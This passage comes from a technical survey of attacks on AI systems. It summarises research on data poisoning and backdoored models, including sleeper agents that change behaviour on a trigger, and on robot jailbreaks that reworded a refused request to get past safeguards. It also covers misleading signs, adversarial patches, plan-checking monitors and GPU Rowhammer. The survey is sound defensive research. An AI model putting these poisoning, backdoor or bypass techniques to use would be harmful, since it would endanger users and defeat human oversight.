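If three agents each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always fail together, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and the extra agents add cost without reducing errors.

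Copies of one model are likely to fail together because they have the same learned weaknesses and often read the same hostile text. Their answers vary a little at random, but an attack that reliably deceives one copy will usually deceive the rest. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that 12 of 15 academic designs for AI trading systems used models from the GPT-4 family. Mixing models helps, but less than the formula suggests, because different models also make correlated errors, according to evidence the same paper cites from more than 350 models. Voters also need to see the original evidence. If they all rely on one deceived agent's summary, even different models may agree on the same false statement.

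Stricter voting schemes allow for members that send false messages, or different messages to different members. A group exchanging unsigned messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are faulty. A team of six can therefore tolerate only one faulty member, and a single email that deceives two copies of the same model exceeds that limit. Signed messages relax the requirement, but a majority vote can be right only if honest members outnumber deceived ones.

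Limiting fan-out, the number of agents each agent can reach, lowers k. To keep R below 1, k must be less than 1/p, so each agent can have fewer than 20 contacts when p is 5%. At the 63% success rate in Zhang and colleagues' tests, each agent can have only one contact, which would make many groups useless. A fan-out limit therefore works best alongside measures that make each message less likely to succeed.

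The limit has to count readers as well as messages, since one shared file can reach every agent. Even a low fan-out may not contain an attack. In the 30-assistant simulations, no Luna assistant infected more than three others, yet the attack reached at least 60% of the assistants. Screening the most widely read files first would target the main routes of spread without cutting every agent's contacts.

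## Experiments on poisoned datasets and backdoored models

Prompt injections and worms manipulate a model while it is in use. An attacker can also interfere earlier by changing what the model learns, in ways that depend on the attacker's access. "Weights" here means the numbers that a model has learned.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The ability to publish or edit web pages that developers collect | Almost anyone |
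| Fine-tuning data | A way to add examples to a smaller, more carefully chosen set | A labelling contractor, or the publisher of a dataset |
| Finished weights | Control of a copy of the model | Anyone who uploads models to a hub, or an insider |

An attacker who poisons pretraining data needs the least access but has the least control, because they do not know which pages the developer will keep or how later training will go. Someone who uploads a finished model can test the backdoor before release.

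### How outsiders can alter web-scale datasets

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do it. The first exploits image datasets that contain only captions and web addresses, leaving each user to download the images. If a website's domain name expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from that site. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M, the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

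The second method exploits Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, which many developers train on. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can edit the article just beforehand. Moderators may reverse the edit within minutes, but the snapshot will still contain it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did not limit or ban the editor.

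They looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain method and found none. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a later case, from 2025, in which a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards.

Public comment sections offer a broader route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, then ran an openly published data-cleaning process on them. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

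0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

That is a larger share of documents than Wikipedia contributes to the same training set. The estimate may be too high because some real websites block automated comments, and other developers' filters may give different results.

### Why 250 documents were enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to test whether larger models are harder to poison. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models were safer because they train on more text and an attacker would have to poison more of it.

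Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers trained models of all four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents three times.

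They then gave the models 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much less predictable the trigger made the output. A rise of more than 50 on their scale meant the output was visibly gibberish. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the data shrank as the models grew:

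| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the percentage had determined success, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest model's 0.0035%. A likely reason it needed fewer is that the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so extra clean documents give the model few examples that contradict the link between trigger and gibberish. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

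Souly and colleagues found further support for this result when they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Putting many in the same training step made each one less effective, so the number of separate training steps that include them may matter too.

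The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Poisoned examples need not look harmful. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a few examples whose whole answer was a word of agreement, such as "Sure", could make a model produce harmful answers. A filter that looks for harmful answers in the training data would miss these examples.

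At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 web pages to get 250 documents into a training set. Automated commenting could plausibly reach that many pages.

### Survival through later training

Souly and colleagues' main backdoor only made models produce gibberish, which is disruptive but much simpler than stealing data. They also found that training on clean data weakened some backdoors. In one fine-tuning test, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

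They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives. In a small simulation, they largely removed the language-switching backdoor by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The simulation favoured the defender because the training examples directly opposed the hidden behaviour. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does may not have such examples.

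Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful target and a more complete training process. They trained three models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

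One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The agent had 32 attempts at each prompt, and the attack counted as successful if at least one attempt produced a harmful command.

| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
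|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates for a single try are lower, but the results show that a harmful backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that the danger rises with model size when the data stay the same. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned text.

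However, this attack used far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500 in a single training run, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. They did not test the file path with that few documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach one of the most advanced models to steal data. Hu and colleagues' models were also smaller than Souly's largest, so neither experiment shows what happens above 13 billion parameters.

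Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19.0 percentage points, of which 2.6 remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point rise.

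The results may differ because the poisoning trained different kinds of behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning can easily alter a general preference, because the preference affects answers to ordinary questions, but a behaviour that depends on a trigger may survive because the clean examples don't contain the trigger. The two studies also used different models and measures, and neither tested this explanation.

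### Backdoors in finished weights

An attacker who has a copy of a model can add a backdoor by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights directly, then upload the result. The upload may be a whole model or an adapter, a small file of extra numbers that changes how a larger model behaves. A scan for malicious code would miss the backdoor because it consists only of numbers.

Hubinger and colleagues made this threat widely known with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to behave helpfully until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then to do harm. The behaviour persisted through safety training, especially in larger models. *SilentCall* (2026) extends the idea to tool-using agents. The researchers fine-tuned a downloadable agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a 2026 date and an extra tool call that sent data out. Someone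 who tested the agent only with earlier dates would probably see normal behaviour.

Ordinary evaluations miss backdoors because their questions rarely contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Their finished agents never produced the harmful command on a standard set of ordinary tasks. Testing every possible trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

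Smith and Ingram cite attacks in which shrinking a model for a small device triggers the backdoor. The full-size model can therefore pass even a thorough test that the installed version would fail.

### Searching for the trigger

Some scanners use the model itself to narrow the search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that works in three steps:

1. It feeds the model the markers that normally structure a chat, which can make a backdoored model reproduce fragments of the data that created the backdoor.
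2. It extracts suspicious phrases from those fragments.
3. It ranks the phrases by how strongly the model focuses on them, how predictable they make its output, and whether partial versions have the same effect.

The accompanying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), reports that the first step can often recover complete poisoning examples, including the trigger and the intended response. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and found it effective, with few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that makes a model insert a different flaw into each program it writes would be harder to find.

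The evidence on partial triggers is mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models. But Souly and colleagues found that clean training after the poisoning quickly made their language-switching backdoor less responsive to phrases similar to its trigger. A scanner that relies on near matches may therefore be less effective against backdoors planted early in pretraining.

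*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which can point towards a backdoor's trigger without activating it. In a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases about deployment highest, though none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would still have to work out the exact trigger from these phrases.

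Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested methods for a defender who already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find the situation that causes it, such as the year being 2028. The methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Removing a backdoor

If defenders know the trigger, they can train the model to respond as though it were absent. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) did this for models that fill in missing words rather than writing from left to right. A detector first found the trigger. Further training on 512 clean prompts then reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality. When an attacker tried to hide the trigger's effect from the detector, this mostly weakened the backdoor, reducing its success rate from 82% to 6%.

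Removing a backdoor can depend heavily on detecting it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the model's weights directly, but assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. Detecting the trigger also does not by itself show which part of the model to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that detected triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching many of them off rarely stopped the hidden behaviour. Features elsewhere in the model affected it more.

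Defences work less well when the attacker prepares for them. *Plato's Form* (2026) tested a method that suppresses the parts of a model associated with backdoors. The attacker knew the method and strengthened those parts in advance. The average attack success rate fell, but only to 8.6% on one text-classification task and 11.1% on another.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether training away one backdoor can help remove others whose triggers are unknown. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a version of this idea on a model that finds documents for a search agent. The researchers planted a second backdoor and removed it, but the original remained. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples also failed to remove the original, even when they first deleted 30% of the model's weights. On one set of questions, the trigger still reduced the agent's score by about 29 points.

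### Defences for the data

Developers can try to keep poison out of the data before training. If that fails, they can search the finished model or retrain it. Each defence makes an assumption about the attacker:

| Defence | What it can stop | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Text from unknown or easily edited pages | The attacker cannot publish through a trusted source |
| Fixed hashes | Changes made after the maintainer collected the data | The attacker arrived too late to alter the original |
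| Delayed snapshots | Edits that moderators soon reverse | Moderators will recognise the edit as harmful |
| Filtering | Gibberish, spam and other unusual text | The poison looks different from useful text |
| Deduplication | Many copies of one document | The attacker repeats the same text |
| Trigger search | A fixed phrase that causes a fixed response | The attacker did not use a subtler trigger or response |
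| Clean retraining | Behaviour that the new examples contradict | The attacker cannot influence the new data or make the backdoor resistant to it |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. If the maintainer publishes a hash for each image, users can reject any image that has changed since. This blocks the expired-domain attack, and six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted it. But it also excludes images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hashes.

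Wikipedia could counter malicious last-minute edits by delaying the release of each snapshot and applying moderators' corrections first. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism removed from 50% to 90%. Moderators would still miss poisoned text that reads like an ordinary sentence.

Filters can discard a lot of clean text with little harm, but they must catch nearly all the poison. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack and 100 were not, so a filter would have to remove at least 60% of 250 documents, or 96% of 2,500, to bring the total down to 100. Graf and colleagues' filters were not designed to find poison, and planted comments got through them at a similar rate to ordinary ones. Removing duplicate documents did not change how many got through. Having a model rewrite the text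 removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

Records of where training text came from let a developer treat some of it with more suspicion. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. After an attack, the same records could show which models had trained on the affected pages. The records offer little protection if the attacker works for a trusted supplier.

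Because clean data is hard to guarantee, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which also helps against prompt injection. CaMeL gives less protection against backdoors because its design assumes the planning model is trustworthy. If the trigger is a file path in the user's own request, a backdoored planner can write the harmful command into its program, and CaMeL's labels will mark the command as coming from trusted data. A sandbox that cannot reach the attacker's server would still prevent the download.

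## Experiments on robots and the models that control them

Hostile instructions and backdoors also work against robots, and restoring a file cannot undo the movements they cause. Some experiments test these movements on real robots and others in simulation, but several of the highest success rates come from tests that checked only the model's written plan or command.

### The control loop

Liu and colleagues divide the feedback loop described earlier into stages, which in simplified form are:

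task, memory and camera image → world state → reasoning → plan → action → movement → new camera image

The world state is the robot's estimate of where things are, such as a cup 40 cm ahead. In some robots, separate programs handle the stages. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead turns camera images and a spoken or written task directly into movements, and it may not produce a plan that anyone could inspect.

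Repeating the cycle normally corrects mistakes, because the robot sees that its hand is off target and adjusts. An attack that distorts what the robot sees can reverse this. If each cycle multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error d, then:

eₙ₊₁ = g × eₙ + d

Suppose the error starts at zero and d is 1 mm. If the robot corrects half its error in each cycle (g = 0.5), the error never exceeds 2 mm. If each cycle makes the error 10% larger (g = 1.1), it reaches 16 mm after 10 cycles, 57 mm after 20 and more than a metre after 50. A real arm would hit something before then, and g would vary as it moved, but the size of a change to one image is still a poor guide to the physical danger.

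### Twelve attack surfaces

Liu and colleagues divide the loop and everything it depends on into five layers and twelve attack surfaces. They collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026.

| Layer | Attack surface | What an attacker might do | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Models, data and suppliers | Plant a backdoor before release | 16 | 12 |
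| Outside input | User instructions | Talk the robot into a harmful task | 15 | 8 |
| Outside input | Context and memory | Leave a false note for later tasks | 2 | 2 |
| Outside input | Signs and other readable content | Hold up a sign with a command | 10 | 5 |
| Outside input | Perception and sensors | Distort the camera image | 29 | 20 |
| Outside input | World state and location | Falsify an object's recorded position | 4 | 8 |
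| Decisions | Internal reasoning | Steer the model's intermediate steps | 12 | 10 |
| Decisions | Plans and goals | Replace a step in the plan | 17 | 22 |
| Decisions | Action and tool interfaces | Change the numbers in a movement command | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure | Robot software, networks and cloud services | Alter messages between components | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | Other robots | Send false reports from a compromised robot | 4 | 4 |
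| Execution | Motors and availability | Freeze the robot or change its path directly | 5 | 18 |

An attack's main label is the first boundary it breaks. If someone trains a model to misbehave when a blue mug is in view, the attack belongs under models, data and suppliers, even though the robot detects the mug through its camera. A collision counts as an attack on execution only if the attacker interfered directly with the robot's movement.

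The counts do not follow this rule strictly, because a record can also appear under surfaces that the attack passes through later. The attack column adds up to 149, or about 2.6 surfaces per record. One study of misleading signs appears under both signs and perception, although the robots read the signs correctly. Half the records involve perception, but fewer than half of the attacks may begin by corrupting it.

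Memory is under-researched by any count, with only two attack records. Liu and colleagues expect the subject to become more important as robots keep notes between tasks. Defence research is also uneven, with 46 of the 61 records covering the point where decisions become commands. A check at that point can block a dangerous movement, but it may not detect that the robot's memory is false.

### Jailbreaks that produce movement

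A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does something it would normally refuse. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboPAIR, a method that automates the search for such requests. One language model writes a request and the robot's model responds. Two more models score the response, one for harmfulness and one for whether the robot could run the commands. The first model uses the scores to write another request.

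The researchers tried seven harmful tasks, five times each, on three systems. Direct requests succeeded in 5 of 35 trials on Dolphins, a self-driving model from Nvidia, in 1 of 35 on a wheeled Jackal robot, and in 3 of 35 on Unitree's Go2 robot dog. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on each system. But Dolphins only wrote driving plans for recorded video, so no car moved. On the Go2, a trial counted as a success only if the dog physically carried out the requested action.

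The Jackal and the Go2 relied on GPT-4o and, apparently, GPT-3.5, so these success rates are weak evidence about current models, but two other findings are still useful. In one test, the researchers first asked the dog to deliver a bomb by walking forward a metre and sitting down. When it refused, they asked it just to walk forward a metre and sit down. Rewording requests in this way worked in 34 of 35 trials across the seven tasks. Whether such a command is harmful depends on what the dog is carrying, so a filter that checks only the command cannot determine whether it is safe.

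The Go2's language model could also switch off obstacle avoidance. The researchers used this to make the dog walk into obstacles, so the safeguard failed when the model it was supposed to constrain failed.

### Signs that robots obey

Misleading signs exploit a robot's ability to read. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on models that guide drones and cars. The attacker could not touch the robot or its software, but knew the robot's task and could try out signs on the same model in advance.

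In a simulated emergency landing, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. When the researchers put a sign on the other roof saying it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

They also placed printed signs in front of a small robotic car while another vehicle blocked its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed 4.3% of the time. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign to one side. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with a sign on the vehicle and 42.1% with one to the side. These rates appear to come from photographs taken by the car's camera, so they measure wrong commands rather than collisions.

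In one example, GPT-4o read the sign and noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward. It still told the car to proceed because it took the sign to mean that proceeding was safe. Burbano and colleagues suggest that signs worked better against GPT-4o on new images because the model is better at recognising text.

A sign's appearance also affects how often the attack works. In the landing test with GPT-4o, plain black-and-white signs with well-chosen wording succeeded 25.5% of the time, and this rose to 72.8% when a program also adjusted their appearance. A poorly worded sign succeeded only 6.3% of the time even with its appearance adjusted. A defender who tests a few plain signs could therefore underestimate the risk.

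A sign's wording can be harmless, as it was on the roof, so the remedy is to limit what signs can change about a robot's behaviour. For example, a delivery robot might use a sign to find the right door but ignore one that gives it a new destination.

### Patches that corrupt what robots see

A patch is a printed pattern that makes a model misread the scene. The model might output the wrong position for a cup, and the rest of the robot, though working correctly, would then act on that position. A second sensor that the pattern does not affect could expose the error.

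Liu and colleagues list patches and textured objects that make VLAs move wrongly, and an attack called FreezeVLA that makes them stop acting. Researchers tested FreezeVLA only in simulation. Others tested a patch attack called UPA-RFAS both in simulation and on real robots.

An attack that works in simulation may fail in a real room, where the lighting and camera angle change as the robot moves. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that early flat patches for VLAs worked in simulation but failed in real deployments, partly because they did not work from different viewpoints. Attacks labelled as physical may also not have been tested physically. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labels 14 attacks on machine vision as physical, but for four of them it lists only a driving simulator or a game engine as the test setting.

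### Backdoors triggered by objects and words

Fine-tuning a VLA on clean recordings of a company's own robot erases many backdoors. Zhou and colleagues designed the INFUSE backdoor to survive this by placing it in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least. Its trigger was an ordinary object such as a blue mug.

The INFUSE backdoor had an average attack success rate of 91.0% across three vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation after the models were fine-tuned on clean data. An earlier backdoor, BadVLA, averaged 38.8%. When the researchers put their backdoor in the parts of the model that change most during fine-tuning, its success rate was 10.8% on one of the models. Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them did little to stop INFUSE, since the mug that triggers it remained recognisable.

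On a real Franka robot arm, INFUSE scored 79.8% across three tabletop tasks. This figure needs care, because "success" means that the robot fails at its own task when the trigger is present. The score is calculated as:

(1 − success with trigger ÷ clean model's success with trigger) × (success without trigger ÷ clean model's success without trigger)

In one task, the robot had to knock over an object. The backdoored model succeeded 44% of the time without the mug and 8% with it, while a clean model's success rates were 46% and 45%. This gives a score of 78.6%. Across the three tasks, even the clean model succeeded only 29.3% of the time. The mug reduced the backdoored model's average from 28.3% to 5.3%, a drop of 23 percentage points. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning and disrupt a real arm, but not that the arm performs a harmful action of the attacker's choice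 79.8% of the time.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attacked planners in which robots share a language model on a server and each robot adds a small set of learned parameters suited to its job. The attacker poisons the training of those parameters without changing the shared model. To activate the backdoor, someone must then include a made-up trigger word in the robot's task.

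Across seven language models, the trigger words produced the harmful steps in 97–100% of plans. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of plans contained none of these steps. The team also ran one harmful plan on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand, which showed that a robot could carry out such a plan but did not measure a success rate.

Defenders may be able to expose a crude backdoor by adding random words to ordinary tasks. When the researchers planted ten triggers chosen by hand, other words in the same position also set off the backdoor, up to 71.6% of the time. When the search method chose the triggers, the rate was only 2.5%, so the same check would need many more attempts.

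### From an accepted request to a physical result

These experiments stop at different points in the control loop:

| Experiment | Setting | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, Dolphins | Recorded driving video | A dangerous written plan | 100% |
| Robey and colleagues, Go2 | Real robot dog | The requested movement | 100% |
| Burbano and colleagues, drone | Simulation | Landing on the unsafe roof | 92% |
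| Burbano and colleagues, car | Real car's camera | A command to proceed | 42–93% |
| Zhou and colleagues, VLAs | Simulation | Failure at the robot's own task | 91.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Franka arm | Real robot arm | Failure at the robot's own task | 79.8% |
| Al Nahian and colleagues, planners | Generated text | Harmful steps in the plan | 97–100% |

The measured success rate can depend greatly on the stage at which a test stops. If a model accepts 80% of malicious requests, half of the accepted requests lead to a plan the robot can execute, and 40% of those plans succeed physically, the physical success rate is only 16% (0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40). Plans fail for ordinary reasons, such as an object out of reach or a skill the robot lacks. PAIR, the chatbot jailbreak from which Robey and colleagues developed RoboPAIR, succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials on the Jackal, partly because it led the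 planner to misuse the robot's commands. In the Binghamton experiments, the backdoored planners' *harmless* plans achieved their goals in a household simulator only 45–71% of the time, depending on the model, so many of the harmful plans would presumably have failed too.

A model's text can also make a robot seem safer than it is. Liu and colleagues cite BadRobot, a 2024 study of robots whose words and actions did not match. A model might refuse a request in words but still issue the command, or describe a safe movement while sending the arm unsafe coordinates. Testers therefore need to record the plan, the commands and the final state of the scene, as well as the model's text.

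### Robots that trust other robots

A robot may also act on reports from other robots. If one reports that a corridor is empty, the others may drive through it without checking. An attacker who controls the reporting robot can influence others that were never exposed to the original sign or message.

Only four of Liu and colleagues' attack records concern other robots. InfectBot, one of the four, examines how one compromised robot can spread unsafe actions to others. Another of the four examines hostile instructions that pass between robots. As with the software agents described earlier, authentication would identify the sender of a report but not establish that the report is true.

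Robots have an advantage over software agents because they can often check a claim with their own sensors. Liu and colleagues describe a defence called CPV Gate that verifies where a claim came from and then checks it independently. In the corridor, the second robot could slow down until its own sensor confirmed that the way was clear. This delays the robot, and the check fails if the same attack also affects its sensor.

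### Checking plans before the robot moves

Plan checkers look for harmful steps before a robot acts. Some reliably apply written rules, such as never heating a container that holds metal, but someone has to write a rule for each danger. Others use a second language model to judge the plan, which covers more situations but makes the result less predictable.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the trigger-word attack, inserted harmful actions into ordinary household plans from a simulator. In one example, the robot pours detergent into a glass and later pours the contents of the glass into a coffee maker. Each step looks harmless to a checker that has no record of what is in the glass. In the hardest plans, at least five ordinary steps separated the harmful ones.

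PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the room description, then judges one action at a time while keeping a record of what has changed. The researchers compared this with giving the judge the whole plan and the full room description at once. The table gives the results for three of the six judges.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, whole plan | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
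|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these judges, PROTEA caught hardly any additional harmful plans and raised more false alarms, because the judges flagged harmless steps, such as switching on a second light, when given them in isolation. PROTEA was more useful with three other judges, which had caught only 51–79% of harmful plans when given everything at once. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the judge.

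False alarms could make the checker impractical. If half the test plans had been harmless, Grok-3-mini's results would mean it stopped about 7% of harmless plans with the simpler method and 43% with PROTEA. In a home where almost every plan is harmless, the owner would probably switch the checker off.

The study measured accuracy but not delay. PROTEA needs one model call to judge each safe action and another to update its record, so a 20-step plan takes 40 calls. At one second per call, checking the plan would take 40 seconds. That may be acceptable before a robot starts cleaning a kitchen, but it is far too slow for reacting to a child who runs in front of the robot.

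The judge also relies on an accurate description of the room. If a patch hides a person from the camera, the judge may approve a movement towards them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, describe a similar danger in robots that predict the results of their actions before moving. A corrupted prediction makes an unsafe action appear safe, which they call a "predictive safety illusion".

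### Action limits and emergency stops

Action limits restrict a robot's speed, its force or the area in which it may move. A simple program can enforce them in every control cycle without information about the task. They reduce the damage from undetected attacks, but they do not stop harmful actions within the limits, such as slowly pouring detergent into a coffee maker.

An independent safety controller checks the robot's movements with its own software and, ideally, its own sensors. The model should not have a command that disables this controller, like the one that disables obstacle avoidance on the Go2. The controller also needs protection from attackers who bypass the model, for example through a flaw in the robot's firmware or wireless connection.

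Delay matters most when the controller has to stop the robot. The stopping distance is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop once it starts braking. A 20-millisecond delay before braking raises the distance to 0.27 m, and a one-second wait for a language model raises it to 1.25 m. Liu and colleagues suggest running fast geometric checks on every movement and slower model-based checks less often, or when something looks unusual.

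A monitor that checks a robot many times a second must have a very low error rate. At ten checks a second, it makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. A rate of one false stop per 100,000 checks would interrupt the robot about three times per shift.

Attackers can also trigger stops. Liu and colleagues cite *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, a 2026 study in which researchers abused safety triggers to make robots repeatedly stop or refuse, including in tests on a real robot. Ignoring these triggers would be dangerous, so designers need a safe response that still lets the robot do some work, such as slowing down while a separate sensor checks for the hazard. Some robots can't safely stop immediately. A drone that cuts its motors will fall, so its emergency controller has to be able to land it without the model that the attacker may have deceived.

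## Laboratory attacks on chips and memory that run AI

Every defence described so far depends on the hardware computing correctly. Inspecting the model file will not reveal a number that a chip changes while the model runs.

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. Someone in the supply chain has to put it there, and the owner cannot remove it by reinstalling software. An induced fault is an error that an attacker causes in a running chip that was made without tampering. The attacker needs no access to the factory, and reloading the model usually restores its corrupted values.

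### Where an attacker can compromise hardware

| Stage | What an attacker might do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design files | Hide a circuit in a ready-made block that chip designers license | Hardware trojan |
| Design tools | Make a compiler add logic while it translates the design | Hardware trojan |
| Fabrication | Alter the layout at the factory | Hardware trojan |
| Firmware | Replace the built-in software that starts and controls the chip | Malicious software that survives a reinstalled model |
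| Delivery | Swap a board or add a component in transit | Physical tampering |
| Operation | Disturb the memory or power supply | Induced fault |

Secure start-up, which checks the firmware's signature before running it, can block altered firmware but does not detect an extra circuit. The experiments below concern trojans introduced by designers, tools and factories, and faults induced during operation. One of the experiments requires no hardware tampering.

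### Rowhammer on a graphics processor

Graphics processors (GPUs) run most large models. Their memory stores each bit as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. Each time a program opens a row, a little charge leaks from the rows beside it. The memory refreshes the charge every few hundredths of a second, but if a program opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Ordinary permission checks do not stop this attack, called Rowhammer, because the attacker's program never writes to the data it changes.

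Researchers have known for over a decade that repeatedly accessing one row of a computer's main memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a problem called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The card's memory refreshes the neighbours of heavily accessed rows to prevent flips, but it can track only a limited number of rows, and the researchers overwhelmed this defence by accessing decoy rows as well. They found eight bit flips across four memory banks, which together hold about four billion bits. They found none on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

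### Why one flipped bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent E and ten for the fraction F:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

For 0.5, the sign and fraction are zero and the exponent is stored as 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the exponent's highest bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the value becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 to only about 0.5005. A weight of 32,768 dominates any sum that includes it, and the error carries into later layers.

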